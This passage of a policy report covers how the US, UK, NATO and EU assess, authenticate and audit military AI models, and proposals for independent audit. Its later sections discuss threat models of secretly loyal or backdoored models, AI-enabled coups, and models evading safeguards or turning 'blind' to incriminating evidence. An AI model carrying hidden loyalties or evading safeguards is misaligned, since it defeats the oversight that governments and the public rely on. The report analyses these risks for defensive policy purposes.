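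Enforcing a ban on models from certain origins therefore requires inspection, and inspection findings are easier to interpret when a model's origin is known. Congress appears to have recognised part of this, since the report under section 1512 must cover foreign models that staff use without permission.

### Assessing models already in use

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to create a team headed by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Its members come from the armed services, the combatant commands and the offices for research, information technology and acquisition. The team must write a standard framework for assessing AI models, guidelines for buying new ones and a process for approving their uses.

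The framework must set standards for performance, documentation, testing and security, and specify how long an assessment stays valid. It must also include compliance with ethical principles. That gives the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles some support in statute, although the section doesn't name them. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive only non-statutory requirements, so it presumably couldn't remove ethics from the framework altogether.

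The law gives the team until 1 June 2027 to finish. By 1 January 2027, the Secretary must also choose "functional leads", organisations that have expertise in a particular area and can set standards for it. The Pentagon then has until 1 January 2028 to assess every major AI system, and the team disbands at the end of 2030.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, sympathise with Congress's reluctance to write technical thresholds into law, since these would soon be out of date. But they think vague terms and distant deadlines will together make the team's progress hard to judge. Developers release new models many times a year, and NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon only 120 days to revise its procurement processes. Nobody has explained how that faster review fits with the team's guidelines.

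The definition of a "major" system also excludes many systems. To qualify, a system must have at least 500 users in the department each year, support military or administrative work, and be connected to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. A chatbot for drafting personnel reviews could meet all three conditions, but a tool that 40 analysts use to recommend targets could not, because it has too few users. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the definition excludes powerful systems that have few users or are still in research.

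The requirement to brief Congress is also weak. The Secretary must give each briefing within 30 days of a stage's completion, so if the Pentagon never sets up the team, no briefing comes due. The committees would have to notice that they had received no briefings and ask why.

The law also doesn't require the framework to make any office confirm that the model in service is the one the department assessed. If assessors finished with a major system in November 2027 and its vendor supplied a new model in February 2028, the Pentagon would have met the deadline with an assessment of a model it no longer uses. The team may add other elements to the framework, and including a hash for each assessed version would take little effort.

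### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill on what AI companies must report to the Pentagon. Vincent gives its name as the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. It would give the Secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions, and would add voluntary security guidance.

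Those companies would have to disclose their security practices and who has access to the model weights and training. They would report suspected incidents, including theft and sabotage, and any times when a model evaded safeguards, acted without prompting, or behaved in other worrying ways. At least every 90 days, they would certify that this information was still accurate and complete.

Urgent reports would have shorter deadlines. A company would have 72 hours from discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying model behaviour. The seven days would start when the company discovers that the problem is material.

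Much of this had appeared in June in the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), which Gillibrand introduced alone. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), that bill had the same 72-hour and seven-day limits but would also have barred most autonomous lethal weapons. The October version seems to keep what a Republican concerned about espionage could support. Banks talks mainly about adversaries stealing technology, and Gillibrand about the lack of guardrails.

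It is unclear which companies would reach the threshold, because the $200 million figure for each of the Pentagon's four 2025 agreements is a ceiling. All four companies qualify if the ceiling counts, but perhaps none would for some time if only money spent counts.

The disclosures would help with the question of authority, where evidence is currently weakest. An office that receives a signed model could learn how many people were able to alter it before the company signed it. The office could trust the signature more if 15 people had that ability and any change needed two approvals than if 900 people had it. The Pentagon would be relying on the company's own account, though a knowingly false certification could presumably lead to a fraud case.

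Representative Jackson of Texas proposed milder measures in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which calls for guidance on vetting staff, controlling access and watching for unusual activity. The guidance has no financial threshold, so it would also cover small contractors, but it is expressly voluntary.

### One theft, day by day

Suppose the Senate bill is law and a company certifies its information on day 0. The rest of this case is also invented.

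| Day | What happens | What the company owes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | An employee copies the model's weights to a private server | Nothing, because nobody has noticed |
| 50 | A security analyst finds a large transfer in old logs | Possibly the start of the 72 hours |
| 53 | The analyst is still investigating | A report, if "discovery" means the first suspicion |
| 57 | The company confirms that the weights left | Certainly the start of the 72 hours, if it hasn't already reported |
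| 60 | | A report at the latest |
| 64 | Engineers learn that the thief also took a list of prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, and judge this material | The start of the seven days |
| 71 | | A report on the vulnerability |
| 90 | | A new certification that covers all of this |

The Pentagon would hear of the theft between 43 and 50 days after it happened. Most of the delay is the time the company took to notice, which a reporting deadline can't shorten. If the analyst had missed the transfer, the company would have certified on day 90, in good faith, that nothing was wrong.

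The seven-day limit is the easier one to extend because it starts when the company itself judges a problem to be material, so managers could gain time by delaying that judgement. US securities regulators have a similar rule for public companies and address this by requiring them to make the judgement without unreasonable delay.

The Pentagon's response to the report should depend on whether the thief could change the weights or only read them. If the thief only made a copy, the military's own model is unaltered and every hash still matches, but an adversary can now study the weights at leisure and look for inputs that make the model fail. The office might add filters, restrict the model to less sensitive work, and replace it sooner.

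If the thief could also make changes, the office has to suspect every version the company signed after the employee's access began, which may be well before day 10. It should return to an earlier version whose hash it recorded at the time. Without that record, the office would have to ask the company which version is safe while the company's own systems are in doubt. The same applies if the thief took a signing key.

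### The defence bill for 2027

An incident can begin outside a company. For example, after an office edits its system prompt, the model might start naming vehicles it can't see properly. This involves no theft, and the vendor may never hear of it. The Banks-Gillibrand bill wouldn't cover such a case, but a House proposal for the FY2027 NDAA might.

In a May 2026 subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, Section 1501 would create a permanent programme to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the defence department, from development and testing through to use in the field. The programme could connect reports from several offices that saw the same model fail in the same way after the same update, but to do that well, it would need each report to record the model's hash.

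The same draft would have the CDAO create a rapid deployment framework for AI on the department's shared platforms, such as GenAI.mil. It would cover bringing in, securing, authorising and then governing a model. That could help the Pentagon meet its goal of deploying new models within 30 days. But the CDAO already leads the team writing the assessment framework that Congress ordered for June 2027. Unless the two frameworks share their tests, a vendor could face one set to get onto the platform and another to stay there. A third proposal would update the policy on autonomous weapons and require, among other things, a way to revalidate a system quickly.

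The Senate's committee sent its version of the bill to the full chamber on 16 June, and the House passed its own on 22 July. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text. The House published a version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two still differed. None of it becomes law until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it.

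Negotiators can drop or rewrite what a subcommittee proposed in May, so companies should plan from the December text. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a trial of automated tools for managing the security of data in AI systems. Such tools typically find where sensitive data is stored and who can access it. They could reveal that the wrong people have access to training data, but not what a model has learned from it.

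Attaching a proposal to the NDAA greatly improves its chances of becoming law because the act is one of the few bills that Congress passes every year, according to Basumallik and colleagues. Senator Banks seems to have this route in mind, since he presents the reporting duty for AI contractors as part of the NDAA in Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*.

### Cost, small firms and speed

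Contractors' most concrete complaint is that the rules accumulate. An AI company might need a CMMC certificate, compliance with the section 1513 framework, documents on ideological neutrality, and a certification every 90 days. Each requires slightly different evidence about the same computers. Companies have reason to expect trouble because CMMC's start was slow and expensive.

Companies could reuse much of the compliance work across requirements. Congress told the Pentagon to extend existing frameworks as far as possible, and a company could keep one up-to-date record of who can reach its weights and use it for every form. Defence contractors already have 72 hours to report cyber incidents that affect certain defence information, and the Banks-Gillibrand bill would extend that duty to new kinds of incident. Four certifications a year are a modest burden on a $100 million contract.

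The objection is stronger for small firms. A $100,000 assessment is 0.1% of a $100 million contract but 10% of a $1 million one. The Senate bill exempts small firms, but section 1513 has no minimum size, so it would cover a ten-person company that fine-tunes the bridge model. If the Pentagon follows the instruction to tailor the rules, the company might have to protect its training photographs and sign its output, but not meet standards meant for a laboratory with thousands of accelerators.

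Exempting small firms also has a drawback, because contract value is a poor measure of risk. A $5 million contract could pay for a model that recommends targets, and stealing or sabotaging that model could matter more than doing the same to a chatbot used by a million people. A threshold based on what the model does would be fairer but harder to apply, since uses change and someone would have to classify them.

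Hegseth argued for speed in his January memorandum, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Basumallik and colleagues quote this as a sign of how the Pentagon will probably weigh security against delay under section 1513, and they want Congress to check that it does so rigorously. The FY2026 act itself promotes both security and speed. According to the Congressional Research Service, another of its provisions sets mandatory timelines for officials who authorise cloud systems.

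Delay is a serious objection to assessments that must finish before a model goes into service. It is a much weaker objection to incident reports, which companies send afterwards, or to a quarterly certification that isn't tied to any release. A military that wants to deploy models within 30 days will catch fewer faults beforehand, so it becomes more important to learn quickly about those that appear later.

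A list of everyone who can access the weights at the leading AI companies would also be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, so the Pentagon would have to protect it at least as well as the companies protect their models. Companies could reduce the risk by sending the Pentagon only the number of people with access and their roles, and letting cleared inspectors read the names at company offices. Banks has spoken in particular about Chinese nationals in American laboratories. Rules based on nationality would have the same weakness as the ban on foreign models, since they would miss an American who sells access. Records of what each person does with the weights would cover both foreign nationals and Americans.

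Congress has few ways to make the Pentagon meet deadlines. None of the four sections of the FY2026 act sets a penalty for lateness. According to War on the Rocks, the Senate's bill for 2027 is stricter about reform in general and restricts officials' travel until they meet certain objectives. A similar condition on the overdue products of sections 1512 and 1533 would cost nothing and would at least require officials to disclose whether those products exist.

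## Britain's JSP 936 and allied standards

The UK Ministry of Defence has one AI directive for the whole department, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, whereas the United States has statutes, memoranda and guides. The ministry's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is the public text of Part 1, dated November 2024. Parts of the ministry were already applying the directive in May 2024, when the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency were due to brief an ethics panel on how they were doing so, according to the ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024).

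JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. This makes it easier to read than the Pentagon's AI cybersecurity guide, where the same control may be compulsory for one office and optional for another. But a team that can't meet even a compulsory requirement may depart from it if it assesses and manages the extra risk. The cover note calls much of the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished.

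### Whom it binds and who answers for it

All ministry staff must apply JSP 936, from researchers and buyers to operators of the finished system. Suppliers have duties under it only when staff write them into contracts. The ministry's examples of AI that the directive covers include software that recognises objects in surveillance images, tools that suggest courses of action, and language models used in human resources. The directive excludes common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot where what they produce carries little risk, so it would probably not cover much of the routine drafting that Americans do on GenAI.mil.

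Each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who makes sure projects have proper ethical oversight. Each organisation's board sends a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. By October 2025, 17 organisations had nominated a RAISO, including the Royal Navy and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

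RAISOs set up the process and leave the development, testing and certification of AI systems to project teams and specialists. If a contractor delivered the wrong version of a model, someone else would have to detect the error, and the RAISO would be answerable for whether the organisation had a procedure for doing so.

### How a project reaches a minister

The ministry rates each use of AI for ethical risk on a scale from minor to critical, combining the likelihood of harm with its severity. An organisation can approve minor and moderate risks itself. A major risk needs department-level oversight, for example from the committee that approves investments. A critical risk goes to the Second Permanent Under Secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. Teams must refer uses that involve weapons, or that are novel and contentious, to the ministry's AI policy unit if the ethical risk is high enough.

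This system avoids two problems in the American proposals. The ministry rates each use rather than each model, so one chatbot can have several ratings, which the US Army's layers don't clearly allow. A cheap project can also go to ministers if its ethical risk is high, whereas the Banks-Gillibrand bill would apply only to contracts worth more than $100 million.

The weak point is that approval depends on the residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. Suppose a model picks routes for convoys by looking for damaged bridges. Its risk might be major if drivers follow its advice unchecked but moderate if an engineer checks every bridge on the route. The team promises the engineer's check, gets a moderate rating and needs no senior approval. If the engineer is later too busy to look properly, the risk is major again, but no senior official has considered it.

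### A bridge classifier goes through the directive

British Army engineers who wanted to buy the same bridge-damage model as the American office would start by taking legal advice and carrying out an ethical risk assessment. They would also define the model's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is supposed to work. The domain might be daylight photographs of road bridges, taken from 100 to 500 metres away, with or without snow.

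The contractor must then show that it has the people, processes and experience to deliver a product fit for that use. It must also document the provenance of all training and testing data, including third-party data. The ministry says this is partly to ensure that the data "does not contain adversarially introduced vulnerabilities". If the contractor built the classifier on an open-source model, it must give compelling arguments that the result still deserves confidence.

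These demands are reasonable for a classifier trained on, say, 40,000 licensed photographs, but much less realistic for a commercial chatbot, whose training data is vast and usually secret. The ministry expects such shortfalls and warns that teams may need to compensate with their own assurance measures. A British office that wanted a leading chatbot would therefore probably have to record a departure from the provenance rule and do more testing itself.

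Before accepting the classifier, the engineers must test it across its whole domain, including the edges, and show that it behaves safely when an input falls outside that domain. A night photograph, for example, should perhaps produce a warning instead of a confident answer. They must use separate data for training, testing and final verification, and a separate team does the verification. Once the classifier is in service, they must monitor both its performance and its surroundings. If the unit moves somewhere with many rail bridges, the classifier may be outside its domain even though the software has not changed.

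In June the contractor offers a new version. The engineers must test both its existing and new behaviour, so repeating the snow tests from March would reveal the fault that the American office found only in December. They must also account for differences between the test system and the one used in the field. If they tested the model on a server and then moved it to a vehicle's smaller computer, the March results would not be enough.

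The directive is less strict about approval than about testing. The engineers must repeat the ethical risk assessment only when material changes to the project's scope or outputs suggest a different risk profile, and a new version that scores slightly better overall might not seem like such a change. The team would decide this itself, and most of its members presumably want the update. The rule is firmer for a system that operates outside acceptable bounds, which must be withdrawn from use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

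### What it asks about the files themselves

All of this assumes the engineers know when the model changes. JSP 936 requires configuration management, the practice of recording and controlling each version of a system and its parts. But the public text does not mention hashes, digital signatures or attestation. A version number in a register is useful for honest record-keeping, but an intruder can alter the model without changing the number.

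The ministry's internal policies may well require signature checks. Before publication, officials replaced direct references to wider internal policies with the words "extant internal policy", and several of those references concern security. Outsiders, including small contractors preparing their first bid, therefore can't tell whether such a requirement exists.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) gives civilians more specific advice. It is voluntary, but it fills several of the gaps.

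| Subject | JSP 936 | Civil code |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Teams must document the provenance of all of it | Developers record where and when they obtained public data |
| Model files | No specific check | Developers release hashes so that recipients can verify components |
| System prompt | Under configuration control, if it counts as data that influences the output | Developers keep a log of changes |
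| New version | Teams must test old and new behaviour | Developers treat a major update as a new model and test it again |
| Return to a safe version | No specific requirement | Operators make sure they can restore a known good state |

The two documents are loosely connected. JSP 936 requires organisations developing AI to review the latest government and commercial standards and consider applying even the optional ones. A project team would therefore breach the directive if it never looked at the civil code, but it could read the code and decide against using hashes.

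### Arguing from claims to evidence

British practice relies on the assurance case, an argument that supports claims with evidence. Kapusta and colleagues propose the same approach for the Pentagon. The Ministry of Defence already requires teams working on safety-related AI to include the new risks from AI in their safety cases.

Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the ministry's research laboratory, distinguishes two kinds of evidence. Process evidence, such as the supplier's track record and quality checks, concerns how people made the system. Product evidence comes from testing the finished system. Most cases need both, because good engineers can still make a bad product and tests can't cover everything.

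Dstl also wants teams to look for negative evidence by trying to make the system fail. It says a team that finds none "probably" hasn't looked hard enough. This is good advice for authentication too, where a team may stop testing a signature check once it accepts the right file, without trying to make it accept a wrong one.

An authentication claim for the bridge model might be "Every result since 1 March came from the version we tested." The engineers could support it as follows.

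- The files match the hashes recorded on the day of the test. This is product evidence.
- The contractor's release procedure makes it hard for one employee to alter a model before signing. This is mostly process evidence, from an inspection or an audit.
- Each server checked the files whenever it loaded them, and the logs have no gaps.
- The check works when it should. The engineers try to load an altered model on 60 randomly chosen machines, and every machine refuses.

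The last item is evidence that machines refuse an altered model. If all 60 machines tested refuse it, the engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 across the fleet would accept it. If they tested only 20, that limit would rise to about one in seven. The hash function is extremely unlikely to fail, so the drill is a search for machines on which somebody has switched the check off.

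An assurance case can carry an authentication claim and, unlike a hash alone, can connect the model file to the people and machines around it. But if the team reviewed the case only once a year, it would not cover a model that somebody replaced after the last review. The logs have to feed into the case continuously, and the team has to decide beforehand what a missing log means. The safest rule is that the claim fails until somebody explains the gap.

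The value of an assurance case also depends on the people who assess it. In a brief on AI that British national security bodies buy from outside suppliers, Powell and Oswald (2024) warn that assessing these cases can easily become a "rubber-stamping exercise". Their framework makes the assurance case the central document and builds on Bailo, the process that the signals intelligence agency GCHQ uses to manage machine learning. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, the framework also deals explicitly with data provenance and accountability along the supply chain.

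Commercial secrecy makes assurance cases harder to review. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which draws on workshops about certifying industrial AI, suggests that a supplier could contribute a module to the buyer's assurance case and hide its internal details. This might be tolerable for an authentication claim, since the buyer can check the model's hash without knowing how the supplier trained it, but the buyer needs to see those details to assess a claim that the model has no backdoor.

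### How far practice has caught up

In October 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence described its progress as at a "formative stage". Every RAISO statement named a shortage of qualified people as the biggest challenge, and organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms. However, the ministry gave no figures for how many AI systems it had assessed, refused or withdrawn, and the organisations were reporting on themselves. The GAO surveyed only ten American projects, but it did so as an outside body and published unflattering answers.

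Part 2 of JSP 936 was supposed to provide detailed guidance. *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a set of AI ethics cards made with Dstl, describes it as a toolkit for assessing ethical risk that is not available to the public. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026. No later version of Part 1 appears to be public.

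The Defence AI Centre, the ministry's technical hub for AI, gave contractors more guidance in 2026 when it issued a practitioner's handbook. Whittaker explains in *AI and Defence* that the handbook has templates for model cards, which record a model's purpose, performance and limits, and for system cards, which cover the system around it. Suppliers don't have to appoint their own RAISO.

The ministry has also begun comparing models before it buys them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* announced a pilot platform in November 2025 that could test up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The platform went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. It is meant for choosing promising products, and fuller testing follows before deployment. Like the Pentagon's planned test harness, the arena should store the hash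 of each model it tests.

Procurement is probably the directive's weakest area. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that recent reforms have sped up British procurement without necessarily addressing what is unusual about AI. It recommends redesigning contracts to fit how the technology works. JSP 936 says only that contracts "should consider" access to data, algorithms and models over a system's life. If the bridge contract leaves this out, the engineers must still test every update but may have no right to the data they need.

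### What NATO has announced and what it has built

In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for responsible military AI, similar to the British and American ones. In 2022 it created the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to turn its principles into practical tools. Each member country nominates one person to the board.

The board's main planned product was a certification standard. *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (NATO Allied Command Transformation, February 2023) reported that work had begun and would finish by the end of that year. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, May 2024), a set of slides by a NATO adviser, listed no finished standard. In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence still described the board as developing one.

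| | Announced | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Principles of responsible use | 2021 | Adopted, and a baseline for members |
| Review board | 2022 | Set up; it met in February 2023 |
| Certification standard | February 2023, for completion that year | Still in development in November 2024; no finished text appears to be public |
| Testing across the alliance | July 2024 | A goal of the revised strategy; no shared test service appears to be public |

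The testing plan in NATO's revised AI strategy is more ambitious than anything in the 2021 version. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the revision expanded a few brief suggestions into detailed instructions. The revised strategy calls for the "key elements" of an alliance-wide testing landscape, which could mean anything from shared laboratories to a list of national ones.

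The founding text that NATO published for the board calls for a "process standard", so even a finished certificate would show only that a developer had worked in an approved way. Like a CMMC certificate, it would not show which files a unit had received, so it would not authenticate a model. NATO's own bodies would have to comply with the standard, but member countries could choose whether to use the board's tools.

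### The European Union's exclusion

Most European members of NATO also belong to the European Union, whose AI Act is the most extensive law on civilian AI. The act excludes AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion applies whether the supplier is a private contractor or a defence ministry.

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems only if they are exclusively for military use, so a company that sells the same product to hospitals and armies must still meet the act's requirements for the civilian product. A European army could ask to see the documents prepared for that purpose, which would save both sides work. But if the company then fine-tuned a copy for the army alone, those documents would describe a different model, and the act would not require new ones.

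In May 2025, the European Defence Agency, which helps EU governments cooperate on military equipment, published a white paper on trustworthy AI in defence. The paper is advisory, and each country still decides what its forces may use. Approval in France or Germany therefore depends mainly on national rules, as it does in Britain.

### Whether one ally can rely on another's approval

Suppose the American office has approved the March version of the bridge model, and the British Army wants to use the same version on an exercise in Estonia. Under JSP 936, the British RAISO or a delegate must first be satisfied that the foreign AI meets UK policy, and somebody must provide a statement of ethical assurance for it. The directive names no ally whose approval the ministry accepts automatically. Britain's duty is weaker when it shares its own AI. The RAISO "should" check, as far as possible, that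 the partner's use would fit British policy.

The ministry has good reasons not to accept an ally's decision automatically. A comparison on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, found that the United States, Britain and NATO word their standards for human control over weapons differently. The differences may be small in practice, but a British official is answerable under British law and can't pass that responsibility to an American colleague. Assessors also disagree about evidence. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* describes different auditors reaching the same result on the same case as an ideal that has not yet been achieved.

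Much of the evidence behind the approval is still reusable.

| From the American office | Use to the British Army |
|---|---|
| Hash of the tested version | It can compare its own copy in minutes and get the same answer as anyone else |
| Results of the snow tests | Good evidence if the photographs resemble Estonian bridges and weather; otherwise it needs local tests |
| Security assessment of the server | Little, if the British run the model on their own equipment |
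| Decision that the risk is acceptable | Worth reading, but the British must make their own |

The hash is the easiest evidence for allies to share because checking it requires no judgement, and the test results are of little use without it. If the vendor hosts the model, Britain would need attestation from the servers that answer its own queries, because the vendor may run a different version for each government.

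Sharing assessments could save allies a lot of work. If five allies each assess the same twelve model versions a year, and a full assessment takes ten working days, they spend 600 days in total. If one ally does each full assessment and all five add two days of local checks per version, the total falls to 240. These figures are invented, but the saving grows with the number of allies and the pace of new releases.

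Governments will not always want to share, however. A list of the photographs on which a model fails would help an enemy more than a colleague, so the most valuable results are likely to have the highest classification. American export controls could also limit what the British may do with a model after they receive it. JSP 936 tells teams to consider whether foreign controls leave them free to maintain, modify and upgrade their AI. An ally may also have altered the model before passing it on, in which case a matching hash would show only that the British had received the version the ally meant to send.

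Allies have cooperated more on advice. In October 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, published guidance on securing AI supply chains. Allies that ask suppliers the same questions can more easily reuse each other's answers, but a government that endorses the guidance does not thereby approve any model.

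Allies that share evidence about a model also need to tell each other when they find faults in it. If the American office finds in December that its approved version misses some kinds of damage, it will stop using that version, but the British engineers in Estonia may go on trusting the March results. The American office could send every ally the hash of the withdrawn version, and each ally could search its machines for that version the same day.

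## Proposals for independent audit of military models

Allies that share a model's test results trust whoever ran the tests. That is usually reasonable, because the buyer wants to catch the developer's mistakes and the developer wants to keep intruders out. But either could gain from secretly altering a model. A developer might make its product favour the company, and an official might want a military model that protects the official's friends. If the two colluded, the developer would sign the altered model, the buyer would record its hash, and every later check would pass.

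### Secret loyalties and several suppliers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes how a few people could use AI to seize power. It identifies company leaders, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to try. An executive could order the company's AI systems to make the next model secretly loyal to that executive. The new model would help build its successors, one of which might eventually control weapons. Human soldiers are a check on such plots because some of them refuse to take part. A later Forethought article, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, gives the example of South Korean commanders who refused orders during the 2024 crisis.

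Much of this concerns systems that don't exist yet. Forethought writes about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyber offence, and says that all the main risks it describes depend on AI far more capable than the models of April 2025. Militaries and governments would also have to give such systems real responsibility before secret loyalties could lead to a coup.

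Some premises of these proposals already hold. Researchers can train hidden behaviour into a model, and auditors often fail to find it. Offensive cyber capabilities may also be arriving early. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies added that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and don't affect the new quantum-resistant standards.

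Forethought recommends that a military buy critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single supplier could subvert enough systems to carry out a coup. The suppliers would also need to use AI from different companies to design their products, because one compromised model could otherwise plant the same loyalty in all of those products.

Suppose each of three suppliers has a 1% chance of delivering compromised systems, and a coup plot needs all three. If the chances are independent, the plot succeeds one time in a million, but the chance that at least one supplier is compromised rises to about 3%. Using three independent suppliers therefore protects well against a coup but slightly increases the risk from a spy, who needs only one way in. If all three suppliers had the same AI write their control software, and that AI was the source of the risk, the plot's chance of success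 would return to about 1%.

The Pentagon already has eight suppliers for its classified networks, but no public document appears to require a supplier to disclose which AI it used to build its product.

Forethought also hoped that contracts would give both sides some power to veto dangerous deployments. It expected such terms to last, since a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. That expectation looks less reliable after 2026, when the Pentagon ordered that its AI contracts include "any lawful use" wording and excluded the company that refused.

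### An evaluator that answers to Congress

An audit is only useful if the auditor wants to find problems. In a 2026 article for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue that US government evaluators have a blind spot because the executive branch has every reason to look for a model that favours its developer or a foreign power, but no such reason to look for one that favours executive branch officials. As an example of the harm, they describe a model that goes "blind" when analysing intelligence that would incriminate the person it favours.

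The executive also has a lot of leverage over developers. It awards their contracts, licenses exports of the chips they need and can bring antitrust cases against them. A company could supply a biased model unprompted if it expected faster approval or a better contract in return. Dillingham and colleagues cite as a precedent the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation. An appeals court called this unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

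One proposal is for Congress to set up a technical team, either in one of its existing agencies or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised lawmakers until they closed it in 1995. The team would have a legal right to test the models the government uses, and would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. In the meantime, independent researchers would audit the commercial models that most officials use.

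The argument is based on incentives. Dillingham and colleagues don't cite a case of an official asking for a secretly loyal model, and pressuring a company to delete posts is very different from requesting such a model. They also overstate one benefit when they say that a company under pressure could credibly reply that auditors would detect any hidden objective. Current audits miss too much for that reply to be credible. The interim plan does little for the military, since an audit of public ChatGPT wouldn't cover a copy fine-tuned on a secret network.

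There is still a gap in motives, but filling it needn't require a new agency. Forethought suggests giving GAO more capacity to audit AI in national security. This would probably be quicker than creating an agency, because GAO already audits the Pentagon for Congress. However, GAO's 2026 review of responsible AI relied heavily on asking officials questions, and examining a model's weights takes different staff.

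In Congress, a majority from the president's party might suppress an embarrassing audit finding, and an opposition majority might exaggerate a harmless one. Sending every audit report to senior members of both parties would reduce both risks.

### The case for keeping evaluation inside

Government evaluators have large advantages. They already hold clearances and work on classified networks, so they can test a model on the secret material it will handle. They can also hide a list of the model's weaknesses from an enemy, which might be harder for a body that reports publicly.

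The NSA's biggest advantage as an auditor is probably its expertise. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack leading models in tests. A new congressional team would have to recruit from the same small pool of people as the NSA and the AI companies.

The encryption episode shows how secrecy can help. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics relevant to encryption. The administration asked them to pause, although VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. This stayed secret for months. The companies might well have said less, or said it later, to a body that publishes its findings.

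Military units also need to know whether they may use a system. If the Pentagon approved a model and a congressional auditor rejected it, the military could not leave commanders to decide which ruling to follow. Emil Michael objected to Anthropic having an "operational veto" and would presumably object to an auditor having one.

These are good reasons to leave most testing where it is, but they don't resolve the concern about motive. The NSA is the best-equipped evaluator, but it is part of the Defense Department, which is the buyer. As a compromise, the NSA could run the main tests, and a small congressional team could repeat a sample of them on the NSA's machines, using questions the NSA hadn't seen.

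### Who evaluates models now

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models and works with their developers. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, so Dillingham and colleagues overgeneralize when they describe executive-branch evaluations as classified. Because the Commerce Department also controls chip exports, developers have reasons to please CAISI that are unrelated to testing.

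The NSA has a leading role in a voluntary programme that began with an executive order in June 2026. Companies can give national security agencies access to their most cyber-capable models up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the programme gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by August the agency wanted access to "all" models. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

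In practice the government seems to have more power than the order gives it. VandeHei reports that the NSA sometimes delays the release of models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Companies that depend on federal contracts and licences may treat a request as an order, much as Dillingham and colleagues would predict. Because the process is secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials stopped a model for being dangerous or for some other reason. There is no public sign that the NSA checks models for loyalty to officials.

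A third group of evaluators is about to start work under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on a model during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements.

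In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by the 31st. Their minimum internal standards for technical controls are due a month later, so auditors could be hired before there are standards to audit against. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Delay matters because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*.

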